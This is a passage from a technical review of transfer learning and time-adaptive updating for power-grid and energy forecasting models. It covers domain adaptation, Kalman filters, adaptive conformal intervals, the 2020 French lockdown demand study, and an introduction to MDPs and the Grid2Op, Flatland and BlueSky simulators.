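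In *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a network stays accurate when the grid changes. Their main test system was the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard simulated grid with 39 nodes, or buses. The source data were 17,000 simulated faults with loads between 80% and 120% of normal. After training on 13,000 of these, the network classified 98.23% of the other 4,000 correctly. In two target scenarios, accuracy fell to 88.87% when the researchers disconnected a bus and its three lines, and to 89.51% when they instead raised every load to 130% of normal.

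The researchers adapted the network by minimising an MMD with a modified kernel. Faults produce some extreme voltage patterns, and a Gaussian kernel is almost zero for any two points that are far apart, so it barely distinguishes far from very far. At a distance of five widths, it equals about 0.000004. The researchers therefore mixed in Student kernels, which fall more slowly. A Student kernel with one degree of freedom still equals about 0.04 at the same distance. They aligned the features across all cases together, then separately for stable and unstable cases. The separate alignment needs labels from the changed grid, which they got by simulating new faults on it. They also trained the classifier directly on those labelled cases.

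The researchers repeated the experiment on a 162-bus system and on a model based on the Nordic grid. The table compares the original network with the adapted one on each changed grid. Missed instabilities are the share of unstable cases that the network classified as stable, and false alarms are the share of stable cases that it classified as unstable.

| Grid and change | Labelled target cases for training | Accuracy | Missed instabilities | False alarms |
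|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39-bus, one bus and three lines out | 800 | 88.87% → 97.75% | 9.23% → 2.15% | 13.03% → 2.23% |
| 162-bus, three elements out | 1,000 | 83.93% → 98.48% | 14.94% → 1.47% | 17.25% → 1.59% |
| Nordic, two elements out | 1,000 | 81.91% → 97.80% | 21.67% → 2.15% | 14.04% → 2.23% |

In the Nordic test, the original network missed about 335 of 1,546 unstable cases, and the adapted one missed about 33. The adapted network's rates of missed instabilities and false alarms are nearly equal, but a missed instability can contribute to a blackout, while a false alarm may only cause an unnecessary precaution. An operator might therefore lower the threshold for flagging a case and accept more false alarms.

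Some of these figures contain an error. The adapted networks have identical rates of missed instabilities and false alarms on the 39-bus and Nordic systems, to two decimal places. The overall accuracy reported for the 39-bus system is also slightly lower than the accuracy for either stable or unstable cases, which is impossible because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two. The discrepancy is only a few hundredths of a percentage point, too small to change the overall conclusion.

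Much of the improvement came from having labelled target data. A new network trained from scratch on the same 800 cases reached 93.26%, compared with 88.87% for the original network. Fine-tuning the whole original network reached 95.36%, adversarial alignment 96.32%, and the best rival method 97.29%. The new method beat that rival by 0.46 percentage points, or about 8 of the 1,800 test cases, which is weak evidence that its special kernel matters.

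The evidence that transfer saves data is stronger. To reach 96% accuracy, Yang and colleagues needed 645 labelled target cases with their method, 1,030 with fine-tuning and 8,600 when training from scratch. Simulating these cases took up most of the update time, which was 41 minutes with their method, about an hour with fine-tuning and more than 8 hours from scratch.

Fine-tuning also steadily reduced accuracy on the original grid, which matters if the disconnected bus later returns to service. The aligned network stayed above 97.5% accuracy on both grids, partly because 170 of the 200 cases in each training batch came from the original grid and 30 from the new one.

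All of these results come from simulated grids. Yang and colleagues leave adaptation without target labels, and the gap between simulated and measured data, to future work. An operator using their method today would need an accurate simulation of the changed grid, because simulation errors would produce wrong labels for both training and testing.

### Sharing parameters across a fleet

A company with 50 similar pumps could train one model for all of them, which would ignore their differences, or 50 separate models, each with little data. Parameter sharing is a compromise. Each pump i has parameters θ₀ + vᵢ, where θ₀ is common to the fleet and vᵢ is the pump's own deviation. Training minimises

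Σᵢ lossᵢ(θ₀ + vᵢ) + w · Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖²

The penalty keeps each deviation small unless the pump's own data justify a larger one. In a neural network, engineers can get a similar effect by sharing the hidden layers and giving each machine its own last layer.

In the simplest case, the model estimates one number per pump, such as its normal vibration level. With the fleet average held fixed, the estimate for a pump with n readings becomes a weighted average:

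estimate = (n · own average + κ · fleet average) / (n + κ)

The constant κ grows with the penalty. Suppose the fleet averages 2 millimetres per second, a new pump averages 3, and κ is 20. After 5 readings, the estimate for the new pump is 2.2, still close to the fleet average. After 180 readings, it is 2.9. A pump with no readings gets the fleet average.

This method needs labelled data from every machine that gets its own parameters, though each may contribute only a little. Ben-David and colleagues note that the theory behind such multi-task learning requires labels from every task but can give useful results even when the best models for the tasks are quite different. Labels are easy to get if the output is a sensor reading such as vibration, but much harder to get for failures, because a single pump may never have failed.

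Ghauch et al. (2025) tested transfer between two identical feed pumps at a nuclear power station. The pumps run in rotation and differ through wear, maintenance and replaced parts. The task was to predict vibration at four points on the second pump from its operating data, with help from the first pump's data. A pump can be running normally, running slowly during refuelling, or switched off, but the data didn't record which. They therefore used software to split each pump's history wherever its statistical behaviour changed, which gave 95 segments for the first pump. They matched similar segments from the two pumps, trained a network on the first pump's matching segments, and then fine-tuned it on the second pump's data with the lower layers frozen.

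This procedure transfers a model from one pump to the other rather than training a joint model for both. It uses MMD to select source data, whereas Yang and colleagues use a form of MMD to train the features. The choice of distance mattered a lot. In three example segments, selection by MMD reduced the mean absolute error by 26%, 32% and 19% compared with a network trained only on the second pump. Selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of the difference between distributions, reduced the error by 28% and 8% in two of these segments but increased it by 6.8% in the third.

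With more than 25 hidden layers, the transferred network did worse than the control at every amount of target data. The paper is inconsistent on this point, since it also lists 50 hidden layers as the optimal setting. With 25 layers, the best results came from transferring only the lowest three, perhaps because the two pumps' signals share basic patterns but not more complex ones. Ghauch et al. acknowledge that they tested only two pumps at one station. Their results can't show how well the method would work across a fleet with different pump models, sites and maintenance histories.

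### When transfer makes a model worse

Negative transfer means that the adapted model is worse than one built without the source. It can happen when the same inputs have different correct outputs in the two settings. For example, a vibration level that is normal for one pump may be a warning sign for another with a different bearing. If the data don't record the type of bearing, alignment cannot separate the two cases. Negative transfer can also happen when classes differ in frequency, when an engineer uses a poor measure of similarity to choose source data, or when the transferred layers contain patterns specific to the source.

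The amount of target data matters as well. Ben-David and colleagues studied models that minimise a weighted mix of the two errors, α · target error + (1 − α) · source error. They show that this mix can differ from the true target error by up to

(1 − α) · (½ d(S, T) + ε*)

This gap comes from the difference between the settings, so more source data doesn't reduce it. As target data accumulate, the engineer can raise α to rely less on the source. Transfer therefore helps most when target data are scarce. An engineer who keeps α fixed as target data accumulate may end up with a worse model than one trained on the target alone.

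To test for negative transfer before deployment, an operator needs labelled target data that was not used in the adaptation. For sensor readings, this data should come from a separate and preferably later period, because readings 10 minutes apart are nearly identical and a random split would put almost the same cases in training and testing. The operator then trains a second model using only the target data used for the adaptation, and compares it with the adapted model on the test data. The comparison should also include the original model, since not adapting it may be the best choice.

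Transfer learning has to be compared with a strong baseline trained from scratch. Ghauch et al. compared networks of equal depth, but a very deep network trained from scratch on little data may be a weak baseline. A fairer test lets the engineer choose the best design for each approach. The plant study by Ashraf and colleagues reports no network trained from scratch on the April data, so its results can be used to rank the three kinds of update but not to tell whether any of them beat training from scratch.

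An average over all test cases can hide negative transfer in some of them. The operator should therefore compare the models under each important operating condition and count missed hazards separately from false alarms. Repeating the training from several random starting points shows whether a difference between the models is larger than the variation between runs.

Transfer learning reduces the number of labelled cases needed for training but not the number needed for testing. In the 39-bus experiment, 645 labelled cases were enough to reach 96% accuracy, but the test set had 1,800. At about 3.5 seconds per simulation, generating the test cases would take around 1 hour 45 minutes, compared with 41 minutes for the update.

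An operator can't run this test without labelled target data. Unlabelled inputs can still reveal a large divergence between source and target, which is a reason not to trust the transfer. A small divergence doesn't show that the transfer is safe, because the same input may have different correct labels in the source and target.

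## Time-adaptive learning: updating a model as data arrive

When true values keep arriving, as they do for electricity demand and wind power, an operator can adjust the model slightly after each one instead of relying on a single transfer. The main choice is how much weight to give the newest observation relative to older ones. Too little weight makes the model lag behind real changes, and too much makes it follow random noise.

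### Exponentially weighted least squares

Take a linear model that forecasts y(t) as θᵀx(t), where x(t) is the list of inputs at step t and θ is the list of coefficients. Ordinary least squares chooses the θ with the smallest sum of squared errors over all past data, so an observation from five years ago counts as much as yesterday's. The exponentially weighted version multiplies each squared error by a power of the forgetting factor, written λ:

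minimise Σ λ^(t−s) · (y(s) − θᵀx(s))², summed over s = 1 to t

The newest observation has weight 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. Setting the derivative to zero gives R(t)θ(t) = r(t), where R(t) is the weighted sum of x(s)x(s)ᵀ and r(t) is the weighted sum of x(s)y(s). A computer can update both sums without storing old data:

R(t) = λR(t−1) + x(t)x(t)ᵀ

r(t) = λr(t−1) + x(t)y(t)

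The previous solution satisfied r(t−1) = R(t−1)θ(t−1). Substituting this into the second line, and replacing λR(t−1) with R(t) − x(t)x(t)ᵀ, gives

θ(t) = θ(t−1) + R(t)⁻¹ x(t) · [y(t) − θ(t−1)ᵀx(t)]

The term in square brackets is the latest forecast error, so each new answer moves the coefficients by a multiple of that error. This procedure is called recursive least squares, and each update takes as much computation after ten years of data as after ten days.

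### How long the memory should be

The weights add up to 1 + λ + λ² + …, which equals 1/(1−λ), so a factor of 0.90 gives a memory of about 10 observations and 0.98 a memory of about 50. Papers define this memory differently. *Adaptive Bayesian Very Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting Based on the Generalised Logit* (Shen, Browell and Castro-Camilo, 2025) uses a formula that gives 19 and 99 for the same two factors. It calculates how many equally weighted observations would have an average as noisy as the weighted one.

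The effect of λ is easiest to see with a single coefficient and x = 1, so that the model only estimates a level. Once R has settled at 1/(1−λ), the update becomes

θ(t) = θ(t−1) + (1−λ) · [y(t) − θ(t−1)]

If the true level jumps, each step closes a fraction 1−λ of the remaining gap, so a fraction λᵏ of the original gap remains after k steps. Each step also adds noise. If the observations have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the variance of the estimate is (1−λ)² · (1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …) · σ², which simplifies to σ²(1−λ)/(1+λ).

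| | λ = 0.90 | λ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, 1/(1−λ) | 10 steps | 50 steps |
| Share of old error left after 10 steps | 34.9% | 81.7% |
| Share of old error left after 50 steps | 0.5% | 36.4% |
| Steady-state noise in the estimate | 0.229σ | 0.101σ |

Suppose demand on a mild Tuesday falls from 50 gigawatts to 42, as in the earlier lockdown example. After 10 steps, the model with λ = 0.90 is still 2.8 gigawatts too high on average, and the one with λ = 0.98 is 6.5 too high. When conditions are stable, the shorter memory makes the typical forecast error here only 2.6% larger than σ, compared with 0.5% for the longer one. But the extra variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients. With ten unrelated inputs, the typical error is about 24% above σ for λ = 0.90 and 5% above it for λ = 0.98.

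*Online Spectral Density Estimation* (2025) notes that there is no clear way to set λ in advance, so it uses a second algorithm to tune λ as data arrive. In their French study, Obst and colleagues instead chose a fixed value by testing candidates on the last year of training data. They avoided online tuning because earlier work had found it computationally heavy and possibly unstable. However, a value that suits a quiet year will probably give old data too much weight after a sudden break.

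Plain forgetting also works poorly for conditions that seldom occur, so the wind power tool of Nielsen and colleagues discounts old data only when similar wind returns. With λ = 0.98 and 200 hours without a strong easterly wind, plain forgetting would shrink the stored weight for that wind from 50 to less than 1, and the next strong easterly reading would determine over half of the new estimate. The tool uses an effective forgetting factor of 1 − (1−λ)w for each combination of wind speed and direction, where w runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the current wind is to that combination.

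### The Kalman filter

A single forgetting factor gives every coefficient the same memory, even if the effect of temperature is stable while the general level of demand is moving. The Kalman filter replaces λ with an explicit assumption about how each coefficient drifts:

y(t) = θ(t)ᵀx(t) + noise with variance σ²

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + random change with covariance Q

Consider a single level again. Before the new reading arrives, the filter holds an estimate θ̂ with variance P. The reading y is a separate estimate of the same level, with variance σ². The most accurate average of the two weights each by the inverse of its variance, which gives

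new estimate = θ̂ + K · (y − θ̂), with K = P / (P + σ²)

The reading reduces the variance from P to P − KP. The level may then drift before the next step, so the filter adds Q. The full version has the same structure, with a matrix P for the uncertainty of all the coefficients:

K(t) = P(t)x(t) / [x(t)ᵀP(t)x(t) + σ²]

θ̂(t+1) = θ̂(t) + K(t) · [y(t) − θ̂(t)ᵀx(t)]

P(t+1) = P(t) − K(t)x(t)ᵀP(t) + Q

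The gain K plays the same role as 1−λ in exponential forgetting. For a single level, the gain settles where Q/σ² = K²/(1−K), so choosing a forgetting factor amounts to guessing how fast the level drifts. A steady gain of 0.02, equivalent to λ = 0.98, is best if the true level typically moves by 2% of σ per step, and a gain of 0.10 is best if it typically moves by 10.5% of σ.

If Q is zero, the filter treats the coefficients as constant and the gain keeps shrinking. After 2,800 daily readings, a new reading moves the estimate of a level by less than 0.04% of the error, so the filter barely reacts to a break.

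An engineer who knows that a break has just happened can raise P by hand. Adding σ² to P lifts the gain to about one half, and if Q is zero afterwards, the gain then falls to a third, a quarter and so on. The share of the old error left after n readings is about 1/(n+1), or 9% after 10 readings and 2% after 50. Over the first 10 readings, this removes the old error faster than λ = 0.90 does, and the noise in the estimate keeps falling afterwards. But if no break has happened, the next estimate takes half its value from one noisy reading, and its error is about five times the usual size for λ = 0.98. The engineer therefore needs good evidence of the break, such as an announced date or a reliable drift alarm.

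The size of the drift can change over time. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load*, de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) use an algorithm named Viking that estimates Q along with the coefficients. Viking still has a setting for how quickly Q may change, which they chose using a validation period.

### Adaptive wind forecasts that give a range

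An operator deciding how much reserve power to hold needs the likely range of wind output as well as a single forecast. A probabilistic forecast can express this range as quantiles. For example, output should stay below the 95% quantile 95% of the time. A forecast is well calibrated if its quantiles match the observed frequencies.

Bessa, Miranda and colleagues (2011), in *Time-adaptive quantile-copula for wind power probabilistic forecasting*, built an early method that keeps such a forecast up to date. It estimates a probability curve for the output by placing a small bump at each past observation and adding the bumps together. A second function, the copula, describes how high forecasts go with high outputs, so that the final curve depends on the current forecast. Both are updated by the rule for a single level, applied to a whole curve:

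new curve = λ · old curve + (1−λ) · bump at the newest observation

To test it, the researchers used simulated data for 15 wind sites in Illinois with a total capacity of 5.19 gigawatts. They left two sites, with 16% of the capacity, out of the data until October to simulate connecting them to the grid that month. The test ran from September to December. The table gives the share of hours in which output stayed below two of the quantiles.

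| Quantile | No updating | λ = 0.999 | λ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86.4% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 15.3% | 11.7% | 15.7% |

The longer memory, about 1,000 hours or six weeks, corrected more of the error than the 200-hour one. A factor of 0.99, which gives a memory of about 100 hours, produced larger deviations than no updating, which Bessa and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. Having few data in the tails probably contributes too, since only about five of the last 100 hours should lie above a 95% quantile. Estimating a tail therefore needs a longer memory than estimating an average.

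In a three-month test at a real wind farm in the American Midwest, memories of 1,000 and 2,738 observations scored best, and a memory of 200 scored worse than the fixed model. The researchers suggest lowering λ after an abrupt change and raising it again later, which is similar to raising P in a Kalman filter. They also warn that faulty measurements contaminate the updates unless software filters them out first.

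### Weighting several models online

An operator who can't tell which memory or model will suit next month can run several and combine their forecasts. At each step, the combined forecast is a weighted average, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. When the correct answer arrives, an algorithm raises the weights of the models that would have reduced the error. The individual models don't need to change, so the combination can react quickly when one of them already suits the new conditions.

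*Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021) evaluates a scheme for combining forecasts by comparing it with an ideal forecast chosen with hindsight, such as the combination with the best fixed weights. The scheme's average squared error equals that of the ideal forecast plus a term called regret, which good algorithms keep small. Two of the three top teams in a competition to forecast a city's electricity demand during the pandemic used methods of this kind.

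Low regret does not help if every model is wrong in the same direction. Suppose the true demand is 42 gigawatts and three models forecast 45, 46 and 48. Every weighted average of these forecasts lies between 45 and 48. Adding a model that forecasts 38 makes a correct combination possible, with weights of 4/7 on 45 and 3/7 on 38. A model with a large error of its own can therefore still improve the combination.

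The weights matter less when the models have similar accuracy. de Vilmarest and colleagues fed forecasts from three weather models into the same model of French electricity demand and combined the results. For day-ahead forecasts, the root-mean-square error in 2024 was 1,000 megawatts with the best single weather forecast, 957 with equal weights and 958 with weights learned online. In 2023, the errors were 1,112, 1,097 and 1,090 megawatts. Most of the improvement in both years came from averaging, and learning the weights online changed the error by less than 1%.

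### Adaptive conformal intervals

Conformal prediction uses the past errors of any model to put an interval around its forecasts. For 90% coverage, the engineer finds the size q that 90% of the absolute errors on a calibration set don't exceed, with a small correction for the number of cases. The interval is the forecast plus or minus q. As *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) explains, the interval contains the outcome with at least the stated probability if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Drift breaks this condition because errors are larger after a change than before it.

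Gibbs and Candès proposed an adaptive version in 2021. Let α be the target miss rate, 0.10 for a 90% interval. At step t, the method builds the interval with a working rate α(t) instead, and then applies the update that *When World Models Lie* (2026) sets out:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ · (α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.01, every miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and every hit raises it by 0.001. The two effects cancel if one outcome in ten is a miss.

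The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates over T steps:

average miss rate − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT)

The working rate stays between −γ and 1+γ. If it falls to 0 or below, the interval covers every possible value, so the next outcome is a hit and the rate rises. If it reaches 1 or more, the interval is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and the rate falls. Because the rate is bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. This requires no assumptions about the data, so it holds through a lockdown or any other drift.

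The guarantee is weak over short periods. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, the average miss rate after 1,000 steps can differ from the target by up to 9.1 percentage points. Over a year of half-hourly forecasts, the limit falls to 0.5 points.

Even if 90% of intervals contain the outcome in the long run, that doesn't mean any particular interval has a 90% chance of containing it. A method whose intervals contained every possible value on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth would meet the target but be useless. Misses can also cluster in the conditions that matter most, such as the coldest hours, when demand is hardest to meet. If coverage is 45% in the coldest tenth of hours and 95% in the rest, the average is still exactly 90%.

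Soon after a break, the method can produce intervals too wide to use. When γ is 0.01, twelve misses in a row bring the working rate from 0.10 to −0.008, and the next nine intervals then cover every possible value. With γ = 0.001, the rate would fall below zero only after 112 misses in a row, or more than two days of half-hourly data, and until then the intervals could keep missing. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) reports that a related method had the same difficulty, with local coverage recovering very slowly after a shift when the learning rate was too low. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) still describes most existing methods as slow to adapt. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), steps that shrink over time let the interval settle while conditions are stable and keep the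 long-run guarantee. However, small steps also slow the response to a later break.

*EnergyMamba* (2026), a model of energy consumption, divides each error by the width of its predicted interval. Hours when the model predicts more uncertainty then get wider intervals, which may make misses cluster less. This scaling can't help when the model wrongly predicts a narrow range.

### French electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown

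Obst and colleagues compared time-adaptive learning and transfer learning on the same sudden break, the French lockdown of March 2020. They started with an additive model, which adds up separate curves for the effects of inputs such as temperature, time of year and type of day. The model also used demand one day and one week earlier. They fitted a separate model for each of the 48 half-hours of the day, on data from January 2012 to August 2019. One step is therefore one day, and each model had at most 30 new observations to learn from during the first month of the crisis.

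For the adaptive versions, the researchers froze the curves and rescaled them with exponentially weighted least squares or a Kalman filter, which left about ten coefficients to update. They ran the filter with Q = 0 and with a Q fitted to the training years, and repeated both runs with a large increase in uncertainty on 16 March.

Fine-tuning also changed the coefficients inside the curves. It started from the fitted French model and adjusted the coefficients in 50 to 100 small steps to fit the lockdown data better. Another version used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. The researchers fine-tuned an Italian model on recent Italian data, scaled the change in each coefficient to the size of French demand, and added the scaled changes to the French model.

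The table gives mean absolute percentage errors.

| Method | 1 September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Exponentially weighted least squares | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0 | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, fitted Q | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0, told the break date | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
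| Kalman filter, fitted Q, told the break date | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned on French data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Correction from Italy alone | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Correction from Italy, then fine-tuned on French data | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Online weighting of all models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The fixed model's error more than tripled in the first month, even though its inputs included the previous day's demand. The model had learned how demand normally changes from one day to the next, such as the rise from Sunday to Monday. During the lockdown, demand on every weekday looked much like a Saturday's, so the model kept overestimating demand. Fine-tuning mainly changed the coefficients on past demand, with the largest drop on Mondays.

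Knowing the break date mattered more than the choice of filter. Without the date, the filter with a fitted Q reduced the error only from 4.83% to 3.66%, because its drift was estimated from years without a comparable shock. With the date, its error fell to 2.73%. Adding the date to the filter with Q = 0 reduced its error from 4.81% to 2.79%, even though it allowed for no drift on any other day. Fine-tuning reached almost the same error, but it also needed the date, since someone had to decide which observations belonged to the new situation.

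The correction from Italy was most useful before France had lockdown data of its own. On 16 and 17 March, its root-mean-square error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the best Kalman version and 3,005 for the fixed model. In the later period, its error was 6.09%, nearly twice that of the fixed model, a clear case of negative transfer. Obst and colleagues explain that Italian demand recovered faster than French demand in the second month. The method recalculated its correction from Italian data alone, so it applied Italy's recovery to France too early. Adding fine-tuning on French data reduced the error to 1.72%, slightly better than fine-tuning without the Italian correction.

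Online weighting gave the lowest error in both periods. One of the combined models treated every day as a Saturday. Its own error in the first month was 6.09%, but it forecast too little while the others forecast too much, so leaving it out raised the combined error that month from 2.54% to 3.01%. In the later period, leaving it out lowered the error slightly, from 1.49% to 1.44%. No method regained its pre-lockdown accuracy in the first month, when the lowest error was still twice the 1.28% that online weighting had achieved before the lockdown.

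The researchers set the break date by hand. The government announced the lockdown, so a forecaster would have known roughly when to act, but many changes on a grid come without an announcement. The researchers chose 16 March, the day before the lockdown officially began, because behaviour had already changed by then. A forecaster at the time could not have been sure of that. The researchers also added the Saturday model because lockdown demand had come to resemble Saturday demand, which was visible only once the data existed.

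They also used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts. This made the comparison between methods cleaner, but real forecasts would have had larger errors. All the results come from one break in one country, so they are better evidence of how the methods behave than of how much error to expect in another break.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests cover longer periods without so large a break. *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (Drobac, Brégère and colleagues, 2026) tests two-day-ahead forecasts of French demand from January 2024 to June 2026, using models trained on data from 2018 to 2023. A fixed additive model had a mean error of 2.16%, and Kalman updating reduced this to 1.85%. The paper's method, SigAdapt, reached 1.66%.

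SigAdapt summarises the recent path of temperature and demand with features called signatures. Two days with the same temperature get different features if one follows a slow decline and the other a sudden drop, which matters because buildings cool slowly. A linear model turns the features into a forecast, and a Kalman filter rescales groups of features each day. The filter skips holidays so they don't distort forecasts for normal days. SigAdapt does this with six memory lengths, from 2 to 168 days, and weights the resulting forecasts online.

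To measure each part's contribution, Drobac and colleagues removed the parts one at a time. Without the Kalman filter, the root-mean-square error rose by 7.9%, and without the online weighting, by 7.6%. Replacing the signatures with plain temperature and demand values raised it by about 38%. Online weighting was more useful here than for the French weather forecasts because the six models made different errors, whose average correlation was 0.61. When they built six models on the plain inputs, the correlation was 0.99 and combining the models barely helped.

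A neural network that was not updated during the test had an error of 1.72%, slightly higher than SigAdapt's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The network was significantly more accurate than the additive model with Kalman updating. It receives recent demand as an input, so its forecasts can follow some changes even though its parameters stay fixed. An operator who has to revalidate every new version may therefore prefer a fixed model with good inputs to an adaptive one that is slightly more accurate. The test contained no shock like that of 2020, so it can't show how accurate such a network would be during one.

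In wind power, the benefit of updating can be very small. Shen and colleagues compared methods at 101 British wind farms, using the last few half-hours of output to forecast the next. They trained each model on one year and tested it on the following one, for 2021 to 2023. Their score measures the error of a whole probability forecast as a percentage of the farm's maximum output, and lower is better:

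| Method | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 3.671 | 3.976 | 3.664 |
| Recursive least squares, λ = 0.9999 | 3.676 | 3.996 | 3.667 |
| Best adaptive method | 3.651 | 3.975 | 3.644 |

The best method adapts both its coefficients and the way it transforms the output data. It improved on the fixed model by about 0.5% in two of the years and by almost nothing in 2022. In every year, plain recursive updating was slightly worse than not updating at all. Another adaptive method came first in 91 of the 303 combinations of farm and year, but last or second to last in 126, because its updates were unstable at some farms. An operator who tested it at a single farm could easily have misjudged it.

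The fixed model was a strong baseline because it was never more than two years out of date and its inputs included recent output. The researchers also excluded 27 farms whose apparent capacity had changed in unusual ways, where updating might have helped most or failed most badly. Shen and colleagues note that adaptive methods follow slow changes well but take time to adjust to abrupt ones.

Engineers can also combine updating with the parameter sharing they use for fleets of machines. In *Adaptive Multi-task Learning for Probabilistic Load Forecasting*, Zaballa, Álvarez and Mazuelas (2025) update models for several regions or buildings together, so that each can benefit from the others' data. They report that their forecasts and uncertainty estimates are better than those of existing methods.

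The recent French studies do not show how much updating helps in everyday operation. Drobac and colleagues and the lockdown study both used observed temperatures rather than forecasts. De Vilmarest and colleagues used real weather forecasts but compared their adaptive models only with one another, not with a fixed model.

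## Adapting systems that choose actions

A policy is the rule a decision system uses to choose an action in each state. The actions it selects affect later states, whereas an error in a demand forecast does not change later demand. If the system opens a coupler at 10:00, that affects the grid's line loadings at 10:05, and a bad action can leave the grid in a state that no later action can repair. If a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an irreparable mistake in each five-minute step, the chance of at least one in a day of 288 steps is 1 − 0.999²⁸⁸, or about 25%.

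A policy also gets less feedback than a forecast. When a meter reading arrives, an engineer can score every candidate forecast against it, including those nobody used. After an operator opens a coupler, the log records what happened, but not what would have happened had it stayed closed. A system can learn about an untried action by trying it, but most actions on a grid are bad. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) tested a policy that picked actions at random on a simulated grid with 14 substations. It lasted 1.6 steps on average, or about eight minutes, while their own method lasted a full week. No operator could allow such exploration on a live network, so researchers train policies in simulators and then transfer them.

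### Markov decision processes and what can change in them

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the usual mathematical description of such a task. Mussi and colleagues use it for power grids, railways and air traffic. It has five parts:

- **States, S.** On a grid, a state includes the layout, the demand, the generation and the flow on each line.
- **Actions, A.** These are the choices available, including doing nothing.
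- **Transition function, P(s′ | s, a).** This is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- **Reward, R(s, a).** This scores each step, for example by subtracting points for overloads and costs.
- **Horizon, H.** This is the number of steps over which the rewards add up.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase the expected sum of rewards. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the state it leads to:

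Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over s′

Here V(s′) is the expected total reward from s′ onwards under the policy. Because of this term, a change in one state can alter the best action in another. Suppose a day without a blackout earns 100 points, and a grid that reaches the evening heavily loaded survives 95% of the time. In the morning, plan X leads to a heavily loaded evening in 30% of cases and plan Y in 10%, but Y loses 2 points. X has an expected score of 70 + 0.3 × 95 = 98.5 and Y has 90 + 0.1 × 95 − 2 = 97.5, so X is better. If a line then fails and survival on heavily loaded evenings drops to 60%, X's expected score falls to 88 and Y's to 94. The policy should now choose Y, even though each plan is as likely as before to lead to a heavily loaded evening.

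Different changes affect different parts of the MDP, and this determines how much of the old data an engineer can still use:

| Change | Part affected | Old data |
|---|---|---|
| A line goes out of service | P, because the same switching action now sends power along other lines; also A, because actions on that line disappear | Misleading wherever the line mattered |
| Demand grows | P, because heavy loads become more likely at the next step | Correct for the loads it covers, but with few heavily loaded cases |
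| The operator allows two open couplers instead of three | A | Still valid for the remaining actions |
| Switching off wind farms becomes more expensive | R | Valid once the engineer recalculates the rewards |

A policy may also lack information about the change. A line outage is a form of concept drift if the policy's inputs don't include the layout. Otherwise, the outage is an unfamiliar input, and the policy has at least a chance of responding correctly.

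### Grid2Op, Flatland and BlueSky

AI4REALNET uses one simulator for each of its three kinds of network. The power grid simulator, Grid2Op, comes from the French transmission operator RTE, which has run the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions since 2019. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes how Grid2Op works. At each five-minute step, the agent can switch lines, move equipment between busbars, change generator output or use batteries. By default, it can change only one substation and one line per step. The episode ends early if any generator or load loses its connection.

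Researchers can vary many operating conditions in Grid2Op. The competition grids have 14, 36 or 118 substations, and some include planned maintenance. The 118-substation grid used in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) has an electricity mix meant to represent 2050, with less than 3% from fossil fuels. Demand and generation follow prepared time series, so an agent trained on them sees the same situations repeatedly. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) explains that an "opponent" can compensate for this by disconnecting lines without warning.

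Other parts of the problem are fixed or missing in Grid2Op. In the competitions, the simulator controls voltage and balances generation with demand. Until version 1.9.9, every substation had exactly two busbars. Grid2Op also calculates a steady-state power flow at each step, so it cannot be used to assess transient stability.

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues write that Grid2Op ends an episode if the agent violates N-1, but van der Sar and colleagues write that its standard rules don't account for any failures. If the latter are right, an agent could complete every simulated day while leaving the grid in a state where a single fault would cause a blackout.

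Flatland is a railway simulator that represents the track as a grid of square cells that each hold one train. Researchers can generate new track layouts and timetables, change the number and speed of trains, and make trains break down at random. This makes it easy to test a policy on an unfamiliar network, but the grid greatly simplifies real signalling and braking.

BlueSky is an air traffic simulator that models individual aircraft. Researchers can change the traffic, aircraft types, routes and wind, and an agent can instruct an aircraft to change its heading, altitude or speed. The standard simulation leaves out much of human behavior, such as pilots mishearing instructions.

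### Grid agents on layouts missing from their training

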